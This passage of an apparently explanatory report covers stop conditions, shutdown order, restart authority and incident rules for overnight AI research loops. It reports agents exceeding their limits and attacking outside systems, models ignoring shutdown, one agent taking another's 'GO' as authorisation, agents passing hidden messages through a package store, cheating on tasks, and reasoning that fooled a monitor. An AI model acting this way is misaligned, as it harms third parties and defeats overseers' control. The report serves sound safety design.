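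The other two rejections came from a failure nobody had planned for. At 10:04 a.m. the emission from the ion source dropped during a measurement. The agent discarded the result and tried again at a spare location, but the signal was about 30% too weak. The agent concluded that the source had not recovered, held the run and called the operator, who realigned the source. The third attempt passed, and the run resumed 13 minutes after the failed repeat finished.

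Nobody had to touch the instrument during the remaining 6.7 hours and 28 measurements. Operators spent a total of 40 minutes attending to the session. The agent ranked the films correctly by oxygen-18 content, and its estimates of how fast the beam wore them away matched an independent calibration to about 1%.

All this took place between 9:06 a.m. and 5:13 p.m., which may be the most important fact for an overnight run, because the operator was close enough to fix the source within minutes. At 2 a.m. the same hold might have lasted until morning, and most of the 28 measurements that followed might have been lost. People also kept advising the agent during the day. The event log records human messages at 10:25 and 10:52 a.m., and a "full-autonomy handoff" only at 3:45 p.m., about an hour and a half before the end. It lists the 10:25 message as a human instruction to reverse the order of the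 samples in the second half, but the paper's main text attributes that change to the agent during planning.

### Whether fixed rules would have done as well

Ievlev and colleagues ask whether the agent was needed. Of the 35 measurements, 21 met every criterion and went through unchanged, and the three corrections followed from the formula, so a conventional program could have made those decisions. The researchers wrote one afterwards that reproduced the whole sequence from the recorded data, although such rules are easy to write once the programmer knows what went wrong. They argue that the agent was worth using for situations that no criterion anticipated, above all for tracing the weak signal to the ion source rather than the sample.

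Their argument is partly right. The plan already required the run to escalate after the same measurement failed twice, so a fixed program would have escalated if it counted the weak repeat as a failure. But under another rule, a uniform drop in signal was acceptable if the ratios between signals were intact, because the study depended on the ratios. A program might have applied that rule and continued with a faulty source. A simple limit on signal strength would also have been hard to set, since the signal on that film varied by 32% over the study while its isotope results hardly changed.

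The plan also had conflicting instructions for a profile whose shape failed twice. Under one line, the agent was to flag the failure and proceed, but under a general note, any second failure went to the operator. An agent can resolve such a conflict without anyone noticing. Two people working through invented cases before the run would probably have found it.

A sensible compromise is to let the agent add holds but never cancel one that a fixed rule has imposed. The agent can then catch a fault that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a failing ion source, and the worst result of poor judgment is a false stop. One session on one instrument doesn't show how often the agent would notice other unexpected faults, and the researchers warn that its judgment may vary between models and runs.

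### Pausing for advice

A research agent can also consult a person when it isn't sure what they want. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Research, a system that reads scientific papers and analyses data in cycles lasting minutes. In its semi-autonomous mode, an AI agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or ask the user. It pauses when findings contradict each other, when the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions, when more work would add little, or when the next step is a large analysis that the user hasn't requested. The default limit is five cycles.

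This helps a researcher at a desk but would be unworkable overnight. A pause after every five experiments would interrupt the example run 19 times. Most forks in autoresearch don't need a person, because the agent can try one branch, restore the old file and try the other. Low marginal value is a reason to end the run without alerting anyone. A large unrequested analysis justifies a pause, but the harness can detect it more reliably from its cost or from the access it needs.

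Deep Research's other mode has no checkpoints, and the agent works for up to 20 cycles or until its planner proposes nothing more. An overnight loop needs something in between, with few questions about research direction and mandatory pauses for safety and validity problems. Weidener and colleagues tested only how accurately the system analyses data, so there is no evidence yet on whether it pauses at the right moments.

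### Stopping is itself an action

Halting a run can itself cause harm. Abruptly withdrawing steroids from a long-term patient can cause a crisis that tapering the dose would have avoided. Pausing a series of measurements that tracks how atoms spread through a hot film changes the timing and can ruin the experiment. Killing a program while it saves a file may leave the file incomplete. The plan should therefore name a *safe state*, in which the system can be left unattended without further harm, and a route to it from each stage of the work.

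IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They carry over fairly well to computers and laboratory instruments.

| Category | Definition for machines | Computing job | Laboratory instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Kill the program or power off the machine | Cut power to motors, heaters and beams |
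| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or save the experiment, then shut down | Finish the measurement, park the robot arm, then switch off |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Freeze the program with its memory intact | Block the beam but keep the vacuum and temperature steady |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. PACE-SIMS has rough equivalents of all three stop categories. An immediate stop abandons the measurement in progress, a graceful stop completes the current step, and a hold waits with the instrument ready.

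Category 0 is suitable when every second adds harm and cutting the power is safe, as when data is leaving the server. It would be a poor choice for a robot arm that needs power to hold a flask of acid.

Category 1 is the right way to end a normal night, since finishing the current experiment takes at most five minutes. The controlled part needs a deadline, however, because a program that the agent wrote may ignore a request to save and exit. On Linux, a program can catch and disregard the ordinary termination signal, but not the kill signal. The harness can send the ordinary signal, wait 60 seconds and then kill whatever is still running. If the program shows signs of misbehaving, the harness should skip the ordinary signal, which gives the code a last chance to run, and freeze the program from outside.

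A category 2 stop preserves the most evidence but keeps costing money. If the example run goes on hold at 1 a.m. and its rented machine stays on until 6 a.m., the hold costs the $200 that stopping was meant to save. This is why the sample message gave a switch-off time. Keeping the power on for thirty minutes costs $20 and gives anyone who is awake a chance to inspect the live program. After that, the harness saves the memory and files it needs and moves to a category 1 stop.

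Some models have ignored or worked around instructions to shut down in tests, so none of these stops should depend on the agent's cooperation.

### What keeps running after the main program stops

Killing an agent does not cancel the jobs it has already queued. If it has queued 20 experiments on a shared computing cluster, they would run for another 100 minutes and cost about $67, with nobody reading the results. On an instrument the loss could be permanent, since a mass spectrometer would keep running the queue in its own software and destroying sample.

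Cluster software can also treat a deliberate stop as a crash. Many schedulers automatically restart a job that dies, which is useful when a machine fails but undoes the stop when a watchdog has killed the job on purpose. Similarly, a helper agent running in a separate session may detect that its parent has gone and start a replacement, or carry on with its last instruction.

Credentials can keep working after a run has stopped. A 12-hour access token issued at midnight works until noon, even if the run ends at 6 a.m. Until then, any surviving program can use it, as can anyone who finds it in a log. Some kinds of token can't be cancelled once issued, so their lifetime is the only limit. If tokens last 15 minutes and the harness renews them only while the run is healthy, they expire within 15 minutes of the run ending.

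The order of the shutdown matters. A harness that kills the main program and then turns to the queue leaves time for new jobs to start. This sequence is safer:

1. Refuse all new jobs, helper agents and tokens.
2. Cancel the queued jobs and turn off automatic restarts.
3. Stop the helper agents, then the main agent and its programs.
4. Revoke the run's credentials.
5. List everything that still carries the run's label, and call a person if anything is left.

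The harness needs its own credentials to halt a run, because otherwise revoking the run's access could leave the harness unable to complete the halt. If a leak is in progress, the harness should first cut the network and revoke the run's credentials. If equipment is moving or hot, its control program has to bring it to its safe state before the harness stops that program.

The last step works only if the harness labelled each job when it started. An agent that can rent machines or start helpers by itself will leave them unlabelled. It is much easier if every such request goes through the harness, which attaches the label and keeps the list. This step is also simpler in a tier 1 run such as the example, which has no credentials and a single machine. Ending every program under the run's user account and then powering off the machine covers almost everything.

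### Who may restart the run

A run should be easy to stop and harder to restart. Anyone who sees a problem, including the agent, may stop the run, but the agent should never be able to release its own hold. Machine-safety rules separate the two acts physically. Resetting an emergency stop button only makes a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate command to start. A cluster that restarts jobs automatically breaks this rule.

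Who decides should depend on why the run stopped.

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 experiments without improvement | The researcher | A reason to expect progress, such as a new idea to try |
| Missing score | The researcher | The repaired scoring program gives the starting version its known score |
| Implausibly large gain | The researcher and the reviewer | Both have read the edit, and the gain survives retraining |
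| Forbidden state, or an attempt to get around a limit | The reviewer and the owner of anything affected | They know the cause, and the harness now catches the same fault when someone plants it |

As with the original approval, the researcher shouldn't be the only judge of a suspicious success or a breach. Nuclear regulators apply this principle strictly and don't let a plant that has exceeded a safety limit restart without their consent. Under NIH's milder draft, the biosafety committee would review each incident and decide whether the laboratory responded properly and whether it needs further precautions against a repeat.

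PACE-SIMS gives a small-scale example of good evidence for restarting. Normal work could resume only after the failed measurement passed its quality checks on the repaired instrument; the operator's belief that the source was fixed was not enough. The equivalent for autoresearch is another five-minute control run of the untouched starting version.

In the morning, the researcher and the reviewer read the code for the suspicious 1 a.m. edit and look for test text in the training data. They then retrain the edited version five times with fresh seeds, which costs about $17. If the gain holds and they find no leak, the run can continue from that version. Retraining alone would not rule out a leak, because a leak would produce the same excellent score every time. If they find a leak, they return to the last version before the edit and discard anything that depends on the edit.

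Sometimes nobody finds the cause of a breach. Permanently shutting down a $320 experiment that can't reach anything outside its own server would be excessive, so the reviewer could allow another attempt with a shorter time limit and ask the researcher to watch the first hour. If a run uses real credentials or hazardous equipment, an unexplained breach is a good reason not to restart it.

The agent also needs a record of what happened. If its context contains only the goal and the best score, it may repeat the action that caused the stop. The researcher should add the decision to the protected brief that the harness supplies in every cycle, for example: "The edit at 1 a.m. used test text. Do not load that file." If the same condition stops the run again after the restart, the run should stay stopped until someone has found out why. PACE-SIMS similarly allowed only one unchanged retry, because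 each further attempt would have used up another piece of the film.

No one should have to make these decisions at 3 a.m., so the night contact needs only two options, to end the run or to leave it on hold. If "continue" is also available, a tired person will sometimes choose it to get back to sleep.

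## Hazards the specification does not list

A night contact can end a run or leave it on hold, but only if a condition has tripped. If an agent does harm that no condition covers, the run continues and nobody is called. Biologists, doctors and engineers know that their lists of hazards are incomplete, and they prepare for the gaps in different ways. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well those methods would work on AI agents.

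### Sending the unclassified case upward

American laboratories look up how to contain a known pathogen in a federal safety manual. The August draft from NIH covers agents that the manual leaves out, such as a newly discovered natural virus or a designed organism. A biosafety committee may not approve work with one of these agents until NIH has authorised it. Under the draft, an agent missing from the lists for risk groups 2 to 4 does not automatically count as group 1, and researchers who assemble an organism from several sources should start by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host.

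This rule works even when nobody knows what the danger is, because people only have to notice that the biological agent isn't in the manual. A laboratory can apply the same default to research loops by putting any permission missing from its tier table in tier 3 until somebody has classified it. For example, if a researcher wants an AI agent to post its results on a noticeboard that other agents also use, and the table doesn't cover noticeboards, the request goes to the full committee. The committee can then add a row to the table so that the next researcher gets a quick answer. Similarly, NIH plans to publish its decisions to lower containment.

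New hazards can be hard to notice because a familiar set of permissions can allow behaviour that nobody has seen. A reviewer can check whether a virus is listed in a manual, but a form that records an AI system's permissions will look the same as last month's even when the behaviour is new.

### TGN1412 and the ten-minute gap

The first people to take a new drug face hazards that no earlier test has revealed. On 13 March 2006, in a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and two received a placebo. All six who received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction and needed intensive care, though none died.

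*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that the researchers had followed the methods current at the time. They had based the starting dose on an amount that seemed harmless in animals. That calculation "proved dangerously wrong", according to the review *TGN1412*, perhaps because the drug's target differs subtly between humans and other primates.

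A longer gap between injections would have limited the damage even though nobody foresaw the reaction. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes the dosing as simultaneous, but Senn, in *Ethical and Practical Issues in Phase 1 Trials in Healthy Volunteers*, says it was not. The regulator had allowed a gap of only ten minutes. If a reaction takes an hour to appear, six more injections can be given at that pace before anyone sees it.

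PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reported that the government's expert group recommended giving risky new drugs to one volunteer at a time. The Royal Statistical Society (2007) wanted every protocol to justify the interval between volunteers and state how long to wait for laboratory results. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007, but its provisions on intervals could have been stronger. In 2016 a volunteer died in Rennes, France, in a trial that raised the same questions. The conference report *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that researchers had already tested other drugs of that type in people, so experience with similar drugs had not been enough to prevent the death. A revised guideline took effect in February 2018.

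Anyone running many agents can copy this by starting one, waiting long enough for problems to appear, and then starting more. It's hard to know how long to wait, because an agent may work properly for hours before it meets an obstacle. A pilot with one agent also can't show how several agents will behave together.

### CAST and harm that looks normal

Staggered dosing helps with sudden, dramatic harm, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed a kind that was much harder to see. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. CAST enrolled patients in whom the drugs had suppressed these beats, then gave some the drug and others a placebo.

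In April 1989 the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended but more than doubled the death rate.

The committee could detect this without knowing how the drugs killed people, because it counted deaths and had a placebo group. Any one doctor would have seen only a few deaths, among patients who were already likely to die. In autoresearch, the score is a convenient stand-in for what the researcher wants, much as the extra heartbeats were a stand-in for the risk of death. A hidden test text and regular control runs of the starting version give the researcher something closer to the death counts and placebo group that CAST's committee had.

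Some clinical trials have no fixed stopping rules. *Tranexamic Acid versus Placebo to Prevent Blood Transfusion during Radical Cystectomy* (Breau, Lavallée and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of a drug that reduces bleeding during bladder removal. A three-member board reviews the data every six months and may recommend stopping the trial over concerns about serious adverse events, but the protocol sets no threshold. The researchers expected no safety problems because earlier trials of the drug had included thousands of patients.

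That is a reasonable choice for a familiar drug, although CAST's doctors had not expected their treatment to kill people either. A more serious concern is that the board's members do not know who received the drug. People can catch a hazard that no rule mentions by using their judgment, but only if they see the right comparison. If CAST's committee had seen only the combined death rate of 5.9%, it might not have been alarmed.

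### Effects, causes and Leveson's objection

An interlock stops a system when a measurement crosses a set limit, without anyone having to judge or explain what went wrong. Examples are a spending cutoff and the circuit that halts the Therac-25's beam at an unsafe dose. A harness can also set limits on data leaving the server, file changes outside the project folder, and load on shared machines. None of these interlocks would respond to a harm that nobody chose to measure, such as fabricated results.

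Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as specified, so traditional safety analysis, which checks each part for failures, will miss them. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded, their sensors probably sent a brief signal that the software registered as touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software met its requirements. In Leveson's own method, designers start from the losses they want to avoid, then work out which commands could lead to them and in what circumstances.

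Defenders of the older methods can fairly reply that a good hazard study already examines what flows between the parts, and that Leveson's method also depends on people to imagine the circumstances. A trip on the final effect avoids some of the difficulty, since it works whichever interaction produced the effect. But the lander's engine cut-off was itself a kind of effect-based trip, and a false one destroyed the spacecraft. Such trips are safest where stopping does little harm, which is true of most overnight computing but not of all laboratory equipment.

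### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks that they were supposed to work on alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers.

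Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They kept going because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

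This looks a lot like the accidents Leveson describes. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes, and METR's understanding is that the store was never designed to hide one user's activity from another. Together, these parts, impossible tasks and very persistent agents produced a message board that nobody had planned. Ordinary component failures mattered too, since the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws.

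One agent hesitated, noting that the task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Someone writing a run plan for isolated agents would have no reason to state that agents can't authorise one another. A rule that only the people named in the plan can grant permission would have covered this case even if nobody had predicted it.

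OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack, which began on 11 July.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The people who handled the July outage did not know about it |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
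| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package store | Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI began stopping the runs |

The agents had a new board running by 8 July.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. A misconfiguration left internet access open in seven cybersecurity test runs, although Claude's prompt stated that it had none. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic groups them into four incidents, and Claude broke into real systems in all four. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed in under an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose abort command failed went on to break into another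 organisation's machine, and stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of the same moment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from its run, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

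The prompt probably made this worse, because it stated something false as a fact. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain valid if somebody leaves a connection open. The same advice applies to run plans. A sentence like "the server has no network access" is an assumption, and the harness should test it before the run starts and throughout the night. A plan usually makes only a few such assumptions, so checking them all is far easier than listing every way a run could go wrong.

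### Ten weeks of architecture search

Most failures are mundane. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition network on a shared computing cluster. It submitted roughly 150 training jobs over about ten weeks. It sometimes considered its work finished when it had only submitted a job, mistook queued jobs for running ones, and tried to train on the login host, the machine everyone uses to access the cluster. Safdar and Saadeldin write that each failure was fixable, "but only after it appeared", and that the fix was nearly always a change to the instructions.

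One problem caused no visible failure. The agent found that label smoothing reduced accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on a small dataset, then carried its settings over to a larger dataset, where label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.30 points. It re-tested the settings only after a person told it to.

The study calls its table of human interventions complete, but the table lists only one "reliability repair", while the text describes several failures of this sort. Such omissions can easily happen when someone edits a line of the instructions, the loop works again, and nobody records the near miss separately.

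### Which device would have stopped each one

| Device | OpenAI | Anthropic | Architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher review before the start | Possibly, if a reviewer had asked what agents could write to the package store | Yes, if the reviewer had required a test connection | Yes for the change of dataset, if that change cancelled the approval |
| Starting with a few agents | Not with one agent, perhaps with several hundred | Unlikely, because very few runs went wrong | No, since there was only one agent |
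| Trip on an effect | On 8 July, three days before the attack, if it measured the right connection | At the first outside connection | When training first overloaded the login host |
| Acting on near misses | In late May, more than six weeks before the attack | After the earliest incident, in January, if anyone had noticed it | Only from the second occurrence |

Effect-based trips do best here, but the result for the OpenAI entry depends on where the sensor is. The sandboxes had no internet connection of their own. Agents reached outside through the package store, which was allowed to download software, so a trip on the sandboxes' connections would have recorded nothing unusual. Someone had to decide to monitor the store's own connections, and Leveson's criticism is useful for this kind of decision. A team that had traced how information could move between agents, the store and the internet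 would have had a good chance of putting the sensor there.

The hazard in the architecture search is easier to prevent, because a per-user compute limit on the login host would stop a training program there regardless of why the agent started it.

Near misses gave OpenAI its earliest chance to catch the problem, but the company lost it because different people handled each sign. Sharing near misses also helps other companies find their own incidents. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Months of testing had not exposed them, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The first search still missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR.

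This is a strong argument for NIH's proposed national centre, which would collect near misses and anomalies from many laboratories, remove identifying details and look for patterns. A laboratory that runs research loops could start with a single shared log of every hold, refusal and odd result, including those that turn out to be harmless. According to The Decoder, METR also wants independent investigators to establish, after serious incidents, which safeguards were active and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour.

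A log helps only if people act on its entries. On-call staff at OpenAI understood the June alert correctly and still let the evaluation run. At Anthropic, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, and responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have been expected to pause the evaluation two weeks before the attack, if OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe. An overnight loop should not wait even 30 minutes to pause.

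### When an AI model does the judging

A laboratory may want a second AI model to exercise the same kind of judgment as a monitoring committee overnight, when the committee's members are asleep. Anthropic tested how several of its existing monitors would have handled three of the four incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Would have blocked it near the start | Would have blocked it near the start | Would have blocked it near the start |
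| Classifier that checks each action before it runs | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads the record afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident once the model had described the harm |

The 1% flag rate is the most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The internal research model's actions alone, by contrast, raised no flags, and the monitor caught that incident only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm.

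A sensible response is to run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and to hold the run if either check flags a problem. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also cause more false alarms. Like the agent, the monitor should be able to add a hold but not cancel one.

### What a clean record shows

After a few quiet weeks, a researcher may feel that unlisted hazards are mostly theoretical. The calculation behind the 59 successful drills also shows how much those weeks are worth. If p is the chance of a harmful event in one run, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound after n clean runs of approximately

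**p = 3 ÷ n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30 clean nights, the true rate of harmful events could still be as high as one night in ten. It takes 300 clean nights to bring the bound down to 1%.

The rule of three holds only if someone would have noticed a harmful event. Anthropic knew of no incidents in 141,006 runs before it searched them. Counting them all as clean would have given an upper bound of one bad run in 47,000. The search found six, or one in 23,500, which is twice that bound.

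The runs also have to be independent. Four of those six used the same test against the same real company, so they were closer to one event than to four. Similarly, 30 nights of repeating one safe task provide little evidence of what happens when the agent hits an obstacle.

Most importantly, the agent and the task have to stay the same. When Anthropic later ran different models through a simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. So a new model, or even a new prompt, resets n to zero. If approval for the example run lasts 30 days or until the next model, whichever comes first, a clean record with one approved set-up can never lower the bound much below 10%. The laboratory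 therefore has to rely on tested limits on what the run can reach.

### The price of a catch-all

A rule that halts the run whenever anything looks unusual can also halt runs that are working properly. For example, Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked each of the incidents they were tested on within the first few thousand words of text, because the task itself was to attack a computer. They would have stopped a healthy test just as quickly, so Anthropic leaves them off for these evaluations.

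In the example run, a monitor that checks every experiment for anything strange and raises a false alarm on 1% of them will stop 62% of healthy nights, the same share as the test for harm considered earlier. The loop will complete an average of 62 experiments a night instead of 96, so the laboratory will lose about 6,800 experiments over 200 nights. If an unlisted hazard arises on one night in 200 and the monitor catches 80% of such hazards, it will catch an average of 0.8 in that time. If a lost experiment is worth the $3.33 it would have cost to run, each hazard caught costs about $28,000.

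The hazard rate is invented, but the comparison is still useful. A tier 1 run can do at most a few hundred dollars of direct damage, so the catch-all isn't worth having. For an agent with access to patient records or a furnace, the catch-all could be well worth $28,000.

A better option for most runs is to apply the catch-all only to effects outside the project folder. Inside the folder, strange results are the purpose of the experiment, and the harness can save them for the morning report. Outside it, a healthy run should have almost no effects beyond the few that the plan allows. The harness can therefore hold the run for any other outside effect, whatever its cause, such as a new connection that succeeds, a changed file in somebody else's folder or an unexplained charge. If this produces a false stop on one night in 50, and each stop wastes half a night on average, the loop loses about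 1% of its experiments instead of more than a third.

This would have caught the Anthropic incidents at the first outside connection. If the package store counted as outside, it would probably also have caught OpenAI's agents when they left their first messages there. It would not detect the label-smoothing mistake or a night of fabricated scores, because neither affects anything outside the project folder until somebody uses the results.

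## What laws and laboratory policies require

In December 2026, a laboratory could leave a research loop running overnight with almost none of these precautions and, in most cases, break no law written for AI. The AI rules now in force mainly apply to the few companies that train the largest models, and mostly require them to assess risks and report accidents. Everyone else is still subject to ordinary law, such as data protection law if a loop reads patient records or machine-safety law if it moves a robot arm.

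### The EU's stop button

*Article 14*, published by the European Commission, is the part of the EU AI Act that most resembles a stop condition. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to override its output, and the design should help them stay aware that they may be inclined to trust it too much. The supplier can build in these measures or specify them for the user to put in place.

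Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Such constraints are closer to an interlock than to a stop button. They are more useful for a loop that runs overnight, because a button helps only if someone is awake to press it. However, recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties of their own.

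Few research loops would have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, which cover safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Tuning a language model is not a listed use.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research on an AI system before it is sold or put to use, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows both exemptions in their current form.

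The small model in the example run easily fits the second exemption. The agent that improves it is harder to classify, because a commercial model such as Claude was not developed only for research. A laboratory could argue that the model and its harness together form a new system developed only for research, but it is unclear whether a regulator would agree. A loop that tested its changes on a live hospital ward would probably fall outside the second exemption.

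Article 14 of the EU AI Act is not yet binding, though it is useful as a design guide. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

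### The EU code for the largest models

Separate EU rules already apply to companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. These companies usually comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 3 × 10¹⁹ in the example run's eight hours, roughly 1/350,000 of that threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains both their statement and the chapter.

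The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, and its description of loss of control includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Before selling a model, the company must tell the Commission's AI Office how it uses that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

Its strongest rule, Measure 4.2, allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company finds the systemic risks acceptable. The company must define measurable levels of risk in advance and leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or someone gets around its safeguards. A trip point is set short of a forbidden state for the same reason.

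However, the company chooses the levels and decides whether the model has reached them. Unlike a stop condition, this decision applies to a model rather than a single run, so a company could judge a model acceptable in March and rely on that judgment for months of overnight loops. It must reconsider if the model gains significant new abilities or tools, or after a near miss, but it does not have to halt the loops meanwhile.

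The Commission has had its own enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall takes a model off the market, so it is a slow and indirect way to stop a run inside the company that built it.

### When developers must report an incident

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a much shorter deadline, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

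| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Follow-up | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional |

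ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU code's two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

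- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has the same four items and the same thresholds.

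An agent that breaks into an outside company without injuring anyone would therefore probably count only under the fourth item, if at all. That item excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation of their hacking skills, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would apply to them. The EU code is broader because its serious incidents include cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company might have to report a break-in to the EU within five days even if California doesn't require a report.

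An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, also published by the State Senate, defined safety incidents more broadly. A model acting autonomously without a user's request could count as one if that behavior was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This would have covered some near misses, most of which the current definition leaves out.

New York starts the clock at a better point. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours once a developer has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay by waiting for proof, which was one of the problems with the one-log rule. But the clock won't start if nobody looks for the incident. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, and a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference before then. The EU code's drafters warned that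 companies often lose or overwrite the relevant information before they learn of an incident. Signatories must set up record-keeping beforehand and keep the records for at least five years.

Other laboratories will learn little from the American reports. The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state will start publishing summaries in 2027, and New York will in 2028. Biosafety committees, by comparison, have to publish their minutes. It is also unclear what will happen after a report is made, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

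### Assessing internal use

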